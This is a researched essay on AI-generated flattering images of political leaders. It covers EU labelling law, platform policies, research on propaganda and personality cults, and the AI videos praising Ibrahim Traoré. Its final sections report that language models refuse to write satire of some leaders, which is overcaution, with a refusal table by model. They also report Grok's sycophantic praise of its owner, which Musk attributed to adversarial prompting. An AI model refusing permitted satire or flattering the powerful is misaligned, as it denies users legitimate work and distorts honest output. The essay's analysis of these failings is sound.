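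Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to add marks. That deadline has passed, so both duties are fully in force. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Providers can show they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for both signed data and an invisible watermark. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed data. OpenAI, Google and Meta have signed the code, but Midjourney and xAI were not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. They must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

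The European Commission (2026) counts public authorities as deployers in its July 2026 guidelines. It also includes organisations outside the Union that post deepfakes on the open internet and can expect Europeans to see them. The duty to disclose could therefore apply to a president's press office in Washington, though a European regulator would probably struggle to fine a foreign government. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

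The gap is larger for pictures that supporters make. Article 50 does not require private individuals to label deepfakes they post for personal reasons, and people who merely pass on someone else's picture are not deployers either. If an admirer makes a realistic picture of the president rescuing a child and the president's account copies it, the duty to disclose may apply to neither. Trump gets many of his pictures roughly this way.

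### Fantasy and satire under Article 50

The Commission's definition of a deepfake leaves out scenes that break the laws of nature and could not mislead anyone, such as people flying without mechanical aids. A picture of a flying superhero would therefore need no visible label. The definition covers realistic pictures that falsely appear authentic, even if the person who posts them doesn't intend to deceive. The organisation also has to consider whether children, older people or others who know little about AI are likely to see the picture.

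If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission defines satire as work that uses humour to criticise society, politics, business or public figures. A picture that mocks a president could easily meet that definition, but one that flatters the president who asked for it would usually have to count as fiction or art to qualify for the lighter rule.

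The lighter rule does not apply if viewers could be unsure what kind of work they are looking at, or if a picture both informs and entertains. The White House would therefore have had trouble using the lighter rule for the arrest photograph, even if it meant the picture as a joke. The invented flood rescue would need an ordinary label too. The Commission's examples of deepfakes that get no lighter treatment include a picture implying that celebrities did something that never happened.

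### What the posting platforms do

Most people see a leader's pictures on social media, but Article 50 does not require platforms to label what their users post. The Commission only encourages them to preserve existing marks and labels.

Meta has a standard "AI Info" label and a more prominent "High Risk" label for material that could deceive people about important matters. Its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of its moderation decisions, has repeatedly criticised how Meta uses these labels. In 2025 the board called Meta's failure to label every copy of the same manipulated item "incoherent and unjustifiable" (Engadget, *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'*).

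In November 2025 the board considered a manipulated video that appeared to show a protest in support of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reported that the board agreed Meta could leave the video up but said it should have carried a high-risk label. This case is one of the board's closest to the flood rescue, because false evidence of public support also flatters a politician.

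The board applied the same reasoning to a fake video of war damage in Haifa, Israel, that received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported the video, but Meta never reviewed their reports. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (March 2026) said the video should have had a high-risk label. It also said that being misleading is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict AI-made material, which is close to this section's position. Some board members wanted Meta to both label such posts and stop recommending them.

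The board found that Meta relied too heavily on users to disclose their use of AI. It was also concerned by reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently, even to pictures from its own tools. Even a perfect C2PA record would do little for viewers if the platform didn't use it to display a visible label.

An Oversight Board case about a video of a politician might have clarified when an AI label is necessary. In November 2025 a Facebook page posted an apparently AI-made video of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader. Hundreds of users reported it, but Meta decided it didn't need an AI label, according to the board's *Public Comments Portal*. EFCSN's *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network* describes the video as photorealistic but with exaggerated gestures, so viewers could reasonably have disagreed about whether it was a joke. The user deleted the post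 before the board could decide, and the board dropped the case in May 2026.

Other platforms have taken different approaches:

- **YouTube** announced in March 2024 that creators must disclose realistic altered or synthetic material. It exempted obvious fantasy and beauty filters.
- **TikTok** has required labels on realistic AI-made material since 2023, and began reading C2PA records in May 2024. It has also banned some fakes outright, such as false endorsements by public figures.
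- **X** inherited a rule from its days as Twitter under which it could label or remove deceptively altered media.
- **Truth Social**, where Trump posts most, is not known for labelling AI-made pictures at all.

None of these labelling rules is known to exempt politicians, but some related rules have favoured them. Meta has long told its outside fact-checkers not to rate politicians' own posts, and in January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. In 2019 Twitter introduced a notice for officials' posts that broke its rules but stayed up in the public interest. A platform that gives presidents this much freedom may hesitate to label their pictures as AI-made.

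### Do labels change what people believe?

Experiments suggest labels help somewhat. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) showed social media posts to more than 7,000 Americans. Labels marking the material as AI-made reduced people's belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, whether or not the posts were misleading. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found the same pattern for news headlines, though the effect was only about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

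A label can make people doubt something true. This is a drawback for a leader who has only had a real portrait retouched, and it is a reason to use visible labels only on pictures that could mislead.

Even a label that people believe doesn't always remove a fake's influence. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who accepted a warning that it was fake. Voters who see a picture of a leader rescuing someone might likewise give the leader some credit, even if they know the rescue is invented.

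Labels may be weaker still against persuasion that doesn't depend on deception. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some were told that AI had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

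None of these experiments tested flattering pictures of a leader, and a written argument can be sound whoever wrote it. But the last result supports the main objection to marking, that a label does nothing about praise that deceives nobody. People who see the president in a cape already know the scene is invented, so if the picture still makes him seem stronger, an "AI-made" label gives them no new reason to resist it.

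A defender of marking can reply that voters should judge such praise for themselves and that it is not an image company's job to protect them from it. This is reasonable when the picture is a single joke in a country with a free press, but a label does not help pupils who have to sit beneath a junta leader's portrait.

### Marking and the five test requests

A company that took this position would make all five pictures and put a C2PA record and an invisible watermark in each. It would add a visible label only where viewers might otherwise believe something false.

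| Request | Visible label |
|---|---|
| More handsome portrait | Only if the retouching hides something important, such as signs of illness |
| Superhero | No |
| Crowned king | Yes, if people might think a real magazine had published the cover |
| Christ healing the sick | Only if it could pass for a photograph of a real event |
| Invented flood rescue | Always |

The more handsome portrait is the hardest case. The Commission's guidelines treat minor cosmetic changes leniently but require machine-readable marks for substantial changes to a face. Removing a bruise from the president's hand might count as minor. Even if the company added a label saying "edited with AI", voters would learn that something had changed but not that the president had a bruise.

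## Whether flattering pictures strengthen a leader

A picture of a president in a cape doesn't deceive anyone, so if it strengthens him, it must do so in some other way. It might win him admirers, discourage his opponents, or please only the people who already vote for him. Research on personality cults explains how praise can help a ruler even when hardly anyone believes it, although most of that research is about dictatorships.

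### Praise that few people believe

Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria for three decades and was officially praised as, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". The political scientist Lisa Wedeen, who did fieldwork in Syria, found that few people believed such claims, and that many of those who repeated them didn't believe them either. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), she argued that the cult strengthened Assad anyway, because it made Syrians act as if they revered him. People who repeat an absurd slogan in public show one another that they will obey, so they learn that they can't count on each other to resist.

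Wedeen retells a story in which an officer ordered his soldiers to describe their dreams. One said he had seen the leader's face in the sky, and another said he had seen the leader crush the sun in his hand. A third obscenely insulted the officer's mother and was beaten for it. The soldiers showed their obedience by inventing dreams that nobody present had to believe, and the third man's answer was dangerous because it showed that a soldier could refuse.

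In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang (2018) explains how unbelievable praise can also work on a whole population. He calls crude messages "hard propaganda" and subtler ones "soft propaganda". Many Chinese people dislike and mock the state's main television news programme, but the government broadcasts it nationwide at seven every evening. Viewers who learn nothing from the news can still see that the state has the money and organisation to impose it on them.

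People may also overestimate how much propaganda affects others. PoliSciData's *Propaganda's Surprising Indirect Impact on Collective Protest in Authoritarian Societies* describes a survey experiment in which Chinese internet users thought that propaganda influenced others more than themselves and expected it to make others less willing to protest. A citizen who dislikes the government might therefore stay at home, expecting few others to protest.

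AI weakens part of the signal of state power that a flattering image sends. A bronze statue takes money and organisation, but anyone with a phone can generate a picture of the ruler as a giant, so the picture alone is poor evidence of a strong state. A government that can make every school hang the picture still displays its power, because this requires head teachers to obey.

### Praise as a test of loyalty

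A ruler surrounded by praise has trouble finding out who means it. Wintrobe (2012), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, points out that a dictator cannot use threats or money to learn whether people genuinely worship him. The political scientist Xavier Márquez argues, in a passage reprinted in *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* (2015), that repression makes the problem worse because it gives everyone a reason to lie.

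A ruler learns more from praise when the person offering it loses something by doing so. Victor Shih made this argument about China in a 2008 article on what he called "nauseating" displays of loyalty. An official who praises one leader extravagantly embarrasses himself in front of colleagues and loses credibility with that leader's rivals, so his praise is evidence of commitment. Shih tested the idea on provincial newspapers' coverage of the "Three Represents", a doctrine promoted by Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, and found that Jiang's factional allies in the provinces tended to echo it more.

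*Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma* (Crabtree, Kern and Siegel, 2020) turns this kind of reasoning into a formal model. It starts from preference falsification, which means saying in public something that one doesn't believe in private. Most people find this unpleasant, but it is easier for loyal people, who half believe the praise, and for unscrupulous people, who don't mind lying. A dictator can use both, and may want loyal people to supervise others and unscrupulous people to run his prisons.

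Márquez (2020), in *Unscrupulous Flattery*, agrees that the model has some merit but doubts that it describes the most famous cults. Stalin already knew how ruthless his senior colleagues were, because he had watched them crush peasant uprisings. Márquez thinks the cult mainly made it harder for them to unite against him, since each had publicly accepted his superior status. Mao Zedong remained suspicious of the people who promoted his cult hardest, including his defence minister, Lin Biao.

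Márquez's work emphasises flattery inflation, in which praise grows more extreme because ordinary praise no longer proves loyalty. If the rewards for praising a ruler are large enough, opportunists copy the loyal, who then need stronger praise to set themselves apart.

Márquez takes an example from the historian Malte Rolf. In the Soviet Union of the 1930s, towns and institutions asked to name themselves after senior leaders, often hoping for something in return. One university wanted the name of Lazar Kaganovich, a close ally of Stalin, partly to secure money for a dormitory. When a lower committee planned a bust of Lenin, the committee above it needed a bigger one. Eventually almost every institution carried some leader's name, so the names no longer distinguished anyone, but an institution without one would have stood out.

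### A worked example

An invented example shows what a cheap image generator could change. Each of a ruler's officials has to decide whether to publish a picture that glorifies the ruler. Being thought loyal is worth 10 to any official. Finding and paying an artist to make the picture costs 3. A loyal official, who half believes the praise, also loses 2 in self-respect by publishing it, while a disloyal one, who despises it, loses 9.

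A loyal official loses 5 in total to gain 10, so he publishes the picture. A disloyal official would lose 12 for the same gain, so he doesn't publish it, and the ruler can tell the two apart.

Then an image generator cuts the production cost to 0. Publishing a picture now costs the loyal official 2 and the disloyal one 9, which is less than the 10 he hopes to gain. Both publish, so publishing doesn't show loyalty. Any production cost below 1 would have the same result.

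The ruler can make praise a test of loyalty again by demanding praise that is 50% more humiliating, such as a picture of him as a sun god instead of a general. The loss of self-respect rises to 3 for the loyal official and 13.5 for the disloyal one, who stops praising him.

| Situation | Cost to a loyal official | Cost to a disloyal official | Who praises the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| An artist makes the picture | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 9 = 12 | Only the loyal |
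| A generator makes it for nothing | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Everyone |
| A generator makes it for nothing, and the ruler demands more humiliating praise | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 13.5 = 13.5 | Only the loyal |

In this example, AI makes ordinary praise easy to produce, so the ruler asks for more extravagant praise, but nobody admires the ruler more as a result.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, the ruler keeps rewarding praise in full even after everyone has learned to produce it. A suspicious ruler would reward it less. If he cut the reward to 5, a disloyal official using the generator would lose 4 by offering praise as humiliating as before, and would stop unless the punishment for silence was worse than 4. Fear can therefore keep people praising a ruler long after he has stopped learning anything from their praise.

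The example also leaves out opportunists. An official with few scruples might lose only 1 in self-respect over the original picture. If the ruler demands more humiliating praise, the loyal official's loss will always grow faster than the opportunist's, so the ruler can't get rid of the opportunist without losing the loyal official first. Crabtree and colleagues would reply that a dictator can find work for opportunists, but opportunists might also betray the dictator for a better offer.

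A ruler may also enjoy praise for its own sake, which might be why a president would share pictures of himself as a king. Crabtree and colleagues assume that a ruler values praise only for what it reveals about loyalty. If he also wants to feel admired, he may promote the best flatterer and learn little about who is loyal.

If a company refuses to make the picture, flattery becomes harder to produce again, which in the example helps the ruler tell his friends from his enemies. This effect would probably be small, since his officials could use another generator. But it means making praise harder to produce doesn't necessarily weaken a ruler.

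Crabtree and colleagues designed their model for dictatorships and for people close to the ruler. Márquez nevertheless suggested, in what he called "idle speculation", that it fitted Donald Trump's first administration better than the classic cults of the 20th century. Trump's associates damaged their reputations elsewhere by flattering him, which showed that they had tied their careers to his. Someone who posts an AI picture anonymously risks much less. An official who defends such a picture under his own name risks more, and so gives the president better evidence of loyalty.

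### Experiments in autocracies

The most direct test of leaders' portraits found no meaningful evidence that they increased support for the regime or compliance with it. In *The Effects of Authoritarian Iconography*, Bush, Erlich and colleagues (2016) exposed randomly chosen participants to official portraits of Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed al Nahyan, then president of the United Arab Emirates. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, and the journal accepted the article before they collected the data, so they had little incentive to search for a striking result.

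The study was small, however, with 123 adult residents tested in a laboratory at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus. *Scientists investigate* (Dolan, 2016) reports that the researchers flashed the portraits subliminally, too briefly for people to notice them. That is very different from passing a giant portrait on the way to work every day. Sarah Bush told Dolan that another image, measure or country might have given a different answer.

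Huang found that propaganda had an effect in China, though not the one a propagandist would want most. In April 2016 he recruited 598 people through a crowd-sourcing website and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first saw a poem idolising Xi Jinping, written by an editor at the state news agency, with a photograph of a slogan promising "absolute" loyalty to the Communist Party. The second read an editorial attacking a well-known critic of the government, the third read a dubious report about the popularity of a state television gala, and the fourth saw no propaganda.

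Overall, people who saw propaganda thought worse of their country and government than those who didn't, and were more interested in moving abroad. But they were also less willing to protest, by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The poem lowered people's opinions the most. Its effect on protest was similar to the overall effect but statistically weaker, so the experiment provides only modest evidence that praising a leader, as opposed to attacking his critic, deters protest.

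Later experiments tested pictures and videos in countries with more open opposition. *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda* (Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of them. In Venezuela in 2020, images that emphasised the government's power to repress made its opponents less willing to say that they would join a protest. In Türkiye in 2022, government videos full of patriotic history had the same effect. The likelihood of opponents saying they would protest fell by six to seven percentage points.

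The researchers repeated the test with nearly 4,000 respondents in Türkiye during the 2023 presidential campaign. The effect on opponents disappeared, although the videos still made them anxious and angry. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's supporters felt a stronger sense of belonging to society after watching the videos and were more willing to join pro-government demonstrations. A ruler might therefore gain more during an election from exciting supporters than from frightening opponents.

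None of these experiments used AI-made material. The Venezuelan images worked by reminding people of soldiers, and a picture of the ruler in a cape doesn't show that any soldier would obey him. The results on protest all come from asking people, shortly after a single exposure, what they would do. The experiments make it plausible that heavy-handed propaganda deters dissent in an autocracy, but they don't show that superhero pictures do.

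### Ibrahim Traoré's AI admirers

Captain Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military leader, is the best-known example of a ruler whose public image depends heavily on AI. In one popular video, an imitation of the American singer R. Kelly sits at a piano and prays for Traoré. One song in Kelly's imitated voice got more than two million views between May and July 2025, according to AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025). Other videos feature fake praise from Beyoncé, Justin Bieber and Pope Leo XIV.

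Some clips show achievements that never happened. *Inside the AI-driven propaganda elevating Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traore*, an investigation by the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa, describes false claims that Traore had launched Africa's first company for aircraft, vehicles and smartphones and had paid off the national debt. In another story, a cow saved him from assassination by blocking his path just before an explosion. Viewers could mistake many of these events for news, so the videos are more like the invented flood rescue than the superhero picture.

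Many of the people who make AI videos praising leaders seem to want money. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* found several accounts that offered courses on profiting from viral AI videos. Some channels reused the same lyrics with different tunes and different imitated singers, which let them post more songs with less work. In August 2024, DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* examined twelve accounts that praised Traoré, other leaders in the region or the Russian president. Two of them promoted a marketing agency in Burkina Faso, and a related YouTube channel had carried an advertisement for a furniture cleaner.

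Other makers appear sincere. Paul Mucheke Wangechi, a Kenyan digital marketer who runs the YouTube channel The Sahel Informer, told New Lines Magazine that he was "just an African crusader" and that AI made his work cheaper. He said people should not use it to invent things, and that he was willing to criticise Traoré.

The role of the state is much less clear. An anonymous specialist in strategic communication from Burkina Faso told AFP that some of the makers worked for a government propaganda unit called the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions, or BIR-C. The source compared the unit to a "digital army" and said it had no direct links with Russia, though Russia amplified its message. An American researcher, also anonymous, pointed to reports of Russian connections, especially in campaigns aimed at Ghana and Nigeria.

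DFRLab found ten accounts posting nearly identical material, which suggests coordination but doesn't show who directed it. Dubawa inferred possible state backing, partly from a newspaper report about Russian disinformation, but acknowledged that the origins of such videos are hard to trace. There is good evidence that some of the campaign is organised and some is commercial, but nobody has shown how much of it the junta ordered, or that Traoré asked for any particular video.

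A rule for image generators that covered only government accounts would therefore miss much of this material, even if the government had secretly paid for it. Rules about consent would work better against the false endorsements, since Beyoncé never agreed to sing about Traoré.

### Reach and persuasion

The videos have reached a large audience. New Lines Magazine reported that more than 26 million people had watched and shared one invented speech by Traoré about Africa's minerals. It also counted 144 million views for the 100 most popular videos it found on TikTok, though that total includes videos about two rival Sudanese generals.

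View counts don't measure how many people changed their minds. One admirer may watch a song twenty times, while another viewer may stop after three seconds or share it to laugh at it. TikTok also tends to recommend more of what people already watch, so the largest view counts may come from people who already supported the leader.

Traoré also has real admirers. At the inauguration of Ghana's president in January 2025, he received probably the loudest ovation of the day, in the judgment of one journalist there. AFP reported that the big wave of videos praising him came a few months later, around the time remarks by an American general provoked protests. On 30 April, tens of thousands of people rallied for him in Ouagadougou, the capital, according to Graphic Online's *Ibrahim Traoré*. AI-made praise was already circulating in 2024, so it might have contributed to the ovation, but his popularity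 could just as easily explain the demand for the videos.

The best evidence of persuasion is anecdotal. Samira Sawlani, a journalist, told New Lines Magazine that acquaintances in Kenya who had little interest in politics repeated social media claims that Traoré was "bringing real change". Her landlady wished Kenya had someone like him. Bilal Tairou, an African fact-checker, thought Traoré's popularity was shallower than it looked, because social media had made "a small message look louder than it is".

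Graphic Online describes AI-made images of demonstrations for Traoré in Nairobi, Harare and New York's Times Square that never took place. If Wedeen is right that a cult works partly by showing people how others behave, a fake crowd could help a ruler more than a fake portrait, because it could make a doubtful citizen think that few others share her doubts.

Researchers would struggle to find out what people in Burkina Faso really think. The junta has expelled foreign journalists, and local ones fear arrest or being sent to the front against jihadists. Frightened people also have good reason to lie to pollsters, just as they do to a dictator. Even if the videos persuade no one, they may help Traoré by crowding out news about the war. Sawlani thought they were "almost blocking out" reports of conflict, displacement and school closures.

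### Experiments in democracies

People in a democracy can usually mock the leader without going to prison, so crude propaganda might have a different effect there. Lutscher and Donnay tested this in *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?*, a study run during the Black Lives Matter protests of June 2020. They showed about a thousand American adults pairs of real pictures that the Trump administration had published. Some showed Trump surrounded by security forces or loyal officials, and others showed him at his desk in the Oval Office.

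The heavy-handed pictures conveyed more strength than the ordinary ones, even to many of Trump's opponents. But they also made his opponents more willing to protest, the opposite of the effect in China and Venezuela. His supporters found the two kinds of picture equally appropriate. So a president may succeed in looking strong and still face larger protests.

The pictures in that experiment were photographs of real events, and Trump's later pictures of himself as a superhero are far less threatening. PsyPost's *TikTok edits can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests* describes an experiment closer to flattery, in which the political scientist Kevin Munger tested short video "edits" that made Trump or Joe Biden look appealing. The videos shifted viewers' ratings of the two men, and the shifts were fairly similar whatever party the viewers preferred. Munger argued that calling such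 videos true or false would be "meaningless" because their purpose is to make a politician look attractive.

This is some of the better evidence that flattery can work on people who aren't already supporters, but an improved rating straight after a video doesn't show that anyone will vote differently. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published the results of 59 experiments on American political advertisements. The effects were small on average and varied little with the message, the sender or the viewer's party. In a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion by AI barely changed people's opinions. Neither study tested flattering AI pictures, but both suggest that a leader shouldn't expect much from a few of them.

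Some research suggests that pictures affect people less when they think AI made them. *Deepfake smiles matter less* reports a laboratory study in which people reacted less strongly to smiling faces that they believed were deepfakes, while angry faces kept their effect. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 participants, in which realistic AI pictures of disasters stirred people's emotions but did not increase their support for climate policies. The pictures also made people resist the message and trust its source less, especially when they suspected or knew that AI was involved.

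When a president posts a realistic picture of himself comforting a child, people who don't support him might feel something and then resent the attempt to make them feel it. Fakes that damage a politician may work more reliably. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, in which a fake hurt a politician's reputation even among viewers who recognised it. If flattering fakes are less reliable than damaging ones, a leader may gain more from humiliating a rival in a picture than from flattering himself.

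There is still no well-known experiment on AI-made pictures that glorify a sitting leader at his own request. Part of the reason, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), is that most research on AI in elections has dealt with deceptive deepfakes and voters' trust. The research it reviews suggests that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters feel about a candidate. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* calls realistic fakes that glorify a politician "glowfakes", a category that would include the invented flood rescue.

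### The slopaganda argument

Thousands of flattering pictures might strengthen a leader even if one picture does little. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) defines its title term as unwanted AI-made content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. It argues that slopaganda differs from older propaganda because a propagandist can produce it in huge quantities, adapt it to different audiences and spread it quickly through social networks.

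Klincewicz and colleagues base their argument partly on the illusory truth effect, the well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a statement after hearing it several times. They also point out that tiny effects could matter in a close election if they reached hundreds of millions of people. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how constant repetition interacts with everything else that persuades people.

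Klincewicz and colleagues' argument about slopaganda fits flattering pictures of a leader only loosely. They did not count Trump's AI posts during the 2024 campaign as slopaganda, because those were one-off acts that relied on his large audience rather than on mass production and targeting. Trump has since posted far more, so the objection about scale is weaker now. But he still shows everyone the same pictures, and many of his followers want to see them, whereas slopaganda is unwanted by definition. The Traoré videos fit the claims about scale and speed better.

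It is also unclear how the illusory truth effect would apply to a fantasy. If a president's account repeats that he rescued a child from a flood, more people may come to believe it, but repeated pictures of him holding up the globe won't convince them that he did. The pictures might still reinforce a vaguer idea, such as that he is strong, but the standard experiments on repetition test statements that can be true or false.

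*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) studied people who make political AI content in India, including political consultants and influencers, and found that they mostly wanted to persuade people rather than fool them. They often made the use of AI obvious to reduce their reputational and legal risks. Their choices show what professionals think is useful or safe, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in voters' opinions.

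### Emotional truth

John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, knows that some of the Traoré speeches are fake. "Even if they're not real, they speak to a truth I feel inside," he told New Lines Magazine. Another viewer wrote under a video that if this was AI, "then let AI lead us".

New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* applies the same idea to Trump. It argues that his supporters know the video of him flying a fighter jet over protesters is fake, but its realism lets them suspend disbelief and enjoy the "emotional truth" that he is the kind of president who would do it. On this view, a realistic fantasy is more powerful than a cartoon even though it deceives nobody.

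Mutuma's remark shows that some people respond this way. The Turkish experiment gives the idea some indirect support, because government videos with little factual content made supporters feel that they belonged and more willing to demonstrate. But if a picture appeals to supporters because it matches what they already believe, it hasn't persuaded them of anything, though it may make them more enthusiastic, which can matter on election day or in a street confrontation.

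The claim about realism is weaker. Prabowo Subianto's chubby-cheeked cartoon charmed at least some Indonesian voters without being realistic. The New Lines essay credits the realism of the fighter-jet video with letting viewers look past the literal scene, but suggests that Trump's picture of himself as Jesus failed because its realism made the message too literal. The claim is hard to test if realism can explain both success and failure. A researcher could start by showing supporters the same scene as a cartoon and as a realistic picture, then comparing how willing each version made them to donate, volunteer or vote.

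### Autocracies and democracies

There is fairly good evidence that heavy-handed propaganda can discourage protest in autocracies, although the effects are modest and may vanish when the opposition is already mobilised. It works best when it reminds people of the state's power, and it can make them like the government less. This evidence supports a stricter rule for portraits that a junta forces people to display. The evidence on softer material is thinner. Zhang and Liu note in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (2025) that little is known about how well the Chinese state's songs, games and video clips win people over. Little is known about the effect of the songs about Traoré either.

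Nobody has shown that flattering AI pictures win votes for leaders in democracies. They may improve some viewers' impressions for a while and give supporters something to enjoy together, but menacing pictures can also prompt opponents to protest. Without good experiments, we can't rule out a small effect that builds up over years. For now, a company can't justify refusing to draw an elected president in a cape by claiming that the picture would strengthen his hold on power.

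## Whether image generators favour the powerful

Even if a heroic picture helps a president little, a generator that drew him as a hero but refused to draw him as a clown would give him an advantage over his critics. Many people would call such a generator sycophantic, meaning that it tends to please or praise people at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In an image generator, sycophancy could mean three things, only two of which are faults.

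### Compliance, unrequested flattery and favouritism

An image generator complies when it makes the flattering picture a user asked for. If a president asks to appear as a knight and the generator draws him as one, it has worked as intended. A company may still have reasons to refuse, such as a risk of deception, but those reasons concern the picture's possible effects on other people.

An image generator adds unrequested flattery if, for example, an aide asks for a plain portrait of the president at his desk and gets one in which he looks ten years younger and has a stronger jaw. This is a fault because the picture doesn't match the request or the president's real appearance, and the aide might publish it without noticing.

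Something similar happens with language models. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight of them and found that, when answering open-ended questions, they protected users' favourable image of themselves 47% more than human respondents did. Companies train models on records of which answers people prefer, and these records also rewarded this behaviour. A company that trained an image generator on the portraits users liked best might get the same result.

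Favouritism by rank means giving a powerful person a better response than anyone else would get to the same request. The favoured person could be the one who asks for the picture or the one who appears in it. Favouritism is the more serious of the two faults, partly because users who see only their own results can't detect it. A published rule that is stricter for heads of state also treats people differently by rank, but it restrains the powerful, and anyone can read and challenge it.

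*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user are separate behaviours in language models, so a company that fixes one may not have fixed the other.

### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

The best-known recent case of extravagant AI flattery involved a company's owner, not a head of state. In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to praise him absurdly on X. It called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts.

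Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", which means wording a request to push an AI system into an answer its makers didn't intend. This may explain some of the posts, but The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the prompts were open-ended. For example, the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked Grok to identify "the single greatest person in history", and it chose Musk (MobileSyrup, 2025). Musk's explanation doesn't fit that question well, since nothing in the wording pushed Grok towards him.

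The cause isn't clear from the episode. It could have been an instruction from xAI, the many admiring posts about Musk on X, or something else. The episode also involved text rather than pictures. In the published tests of pictures, Grok has been permissive about nearly everyone, including Donald Trump, which leaves little room for selective refusals.

### Midjourney's ban on Xi Jinping

Midjourney is the clearest example of an image company protecting one ruler. In 2022 it stopped users from making pictures of Xi Jinping, China's leader. He was then the only world leader whose likeness it banned, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). Users could still make pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin.

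David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, explained on Discord why the company had banned Xi's image. "We just want to minimize drama," he wrote, adding that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay" and would at some point endanger people there who used the service. He also said that Chinese people's access to the technology mattered more than other users' ability to make satire (quoted in Boucher, 2023). According to Fox News, he said that the company banned Xi's image only after users abused it.

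Holz's concern for users in China was reasonable, since the Chinese government punishes people for mocking Xi. But the ban also applied to a Chinese exile in Toronto, who faced a much smaller risk and had an obvious reason to want a picture of him. Sarah McLaughlin, a scholar at the free-speech group FIRE, accused companies like Midjourney of "willingly conducting reputation management for authoritarian governments" (McLaughlin, in *Midjourney CEO Says 'Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay'*).

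The ban favoured Xi, even though it covered heroic pictures of him as well as mocking ones. Chinese state media publish as many admiring pictures of him as he could want, while his critics lost an easy way to ridicule him. According to Techdirt, Holz would not publish Midjourney's list of restricted terms. The company's current rules name no leaders, so they don't show whether the ban is still in force.

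Chinese companies have less choice. ERNIE-ViLG, an image generator that Baidu released in 2022, rejected prompts containing the names of political leaders. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have also barred public AI services from generating material that harms the country's image, so a company that let users draw Xi Jinping as a clown would risk its business.

### What language models refuse to mock

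The best evidence on whether AI systems protect rulers concerns text rather than images. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten language models from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In March 2026 the board asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five, including the United States and Taiwan, do not.

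The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The board sent its requests from Australia and switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so neither the user's location nor those filters explain the difference.

The board asked for a flyer about each named leader five times. The table shows the number of refusals out of five for three of the models.

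| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Türkiye | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
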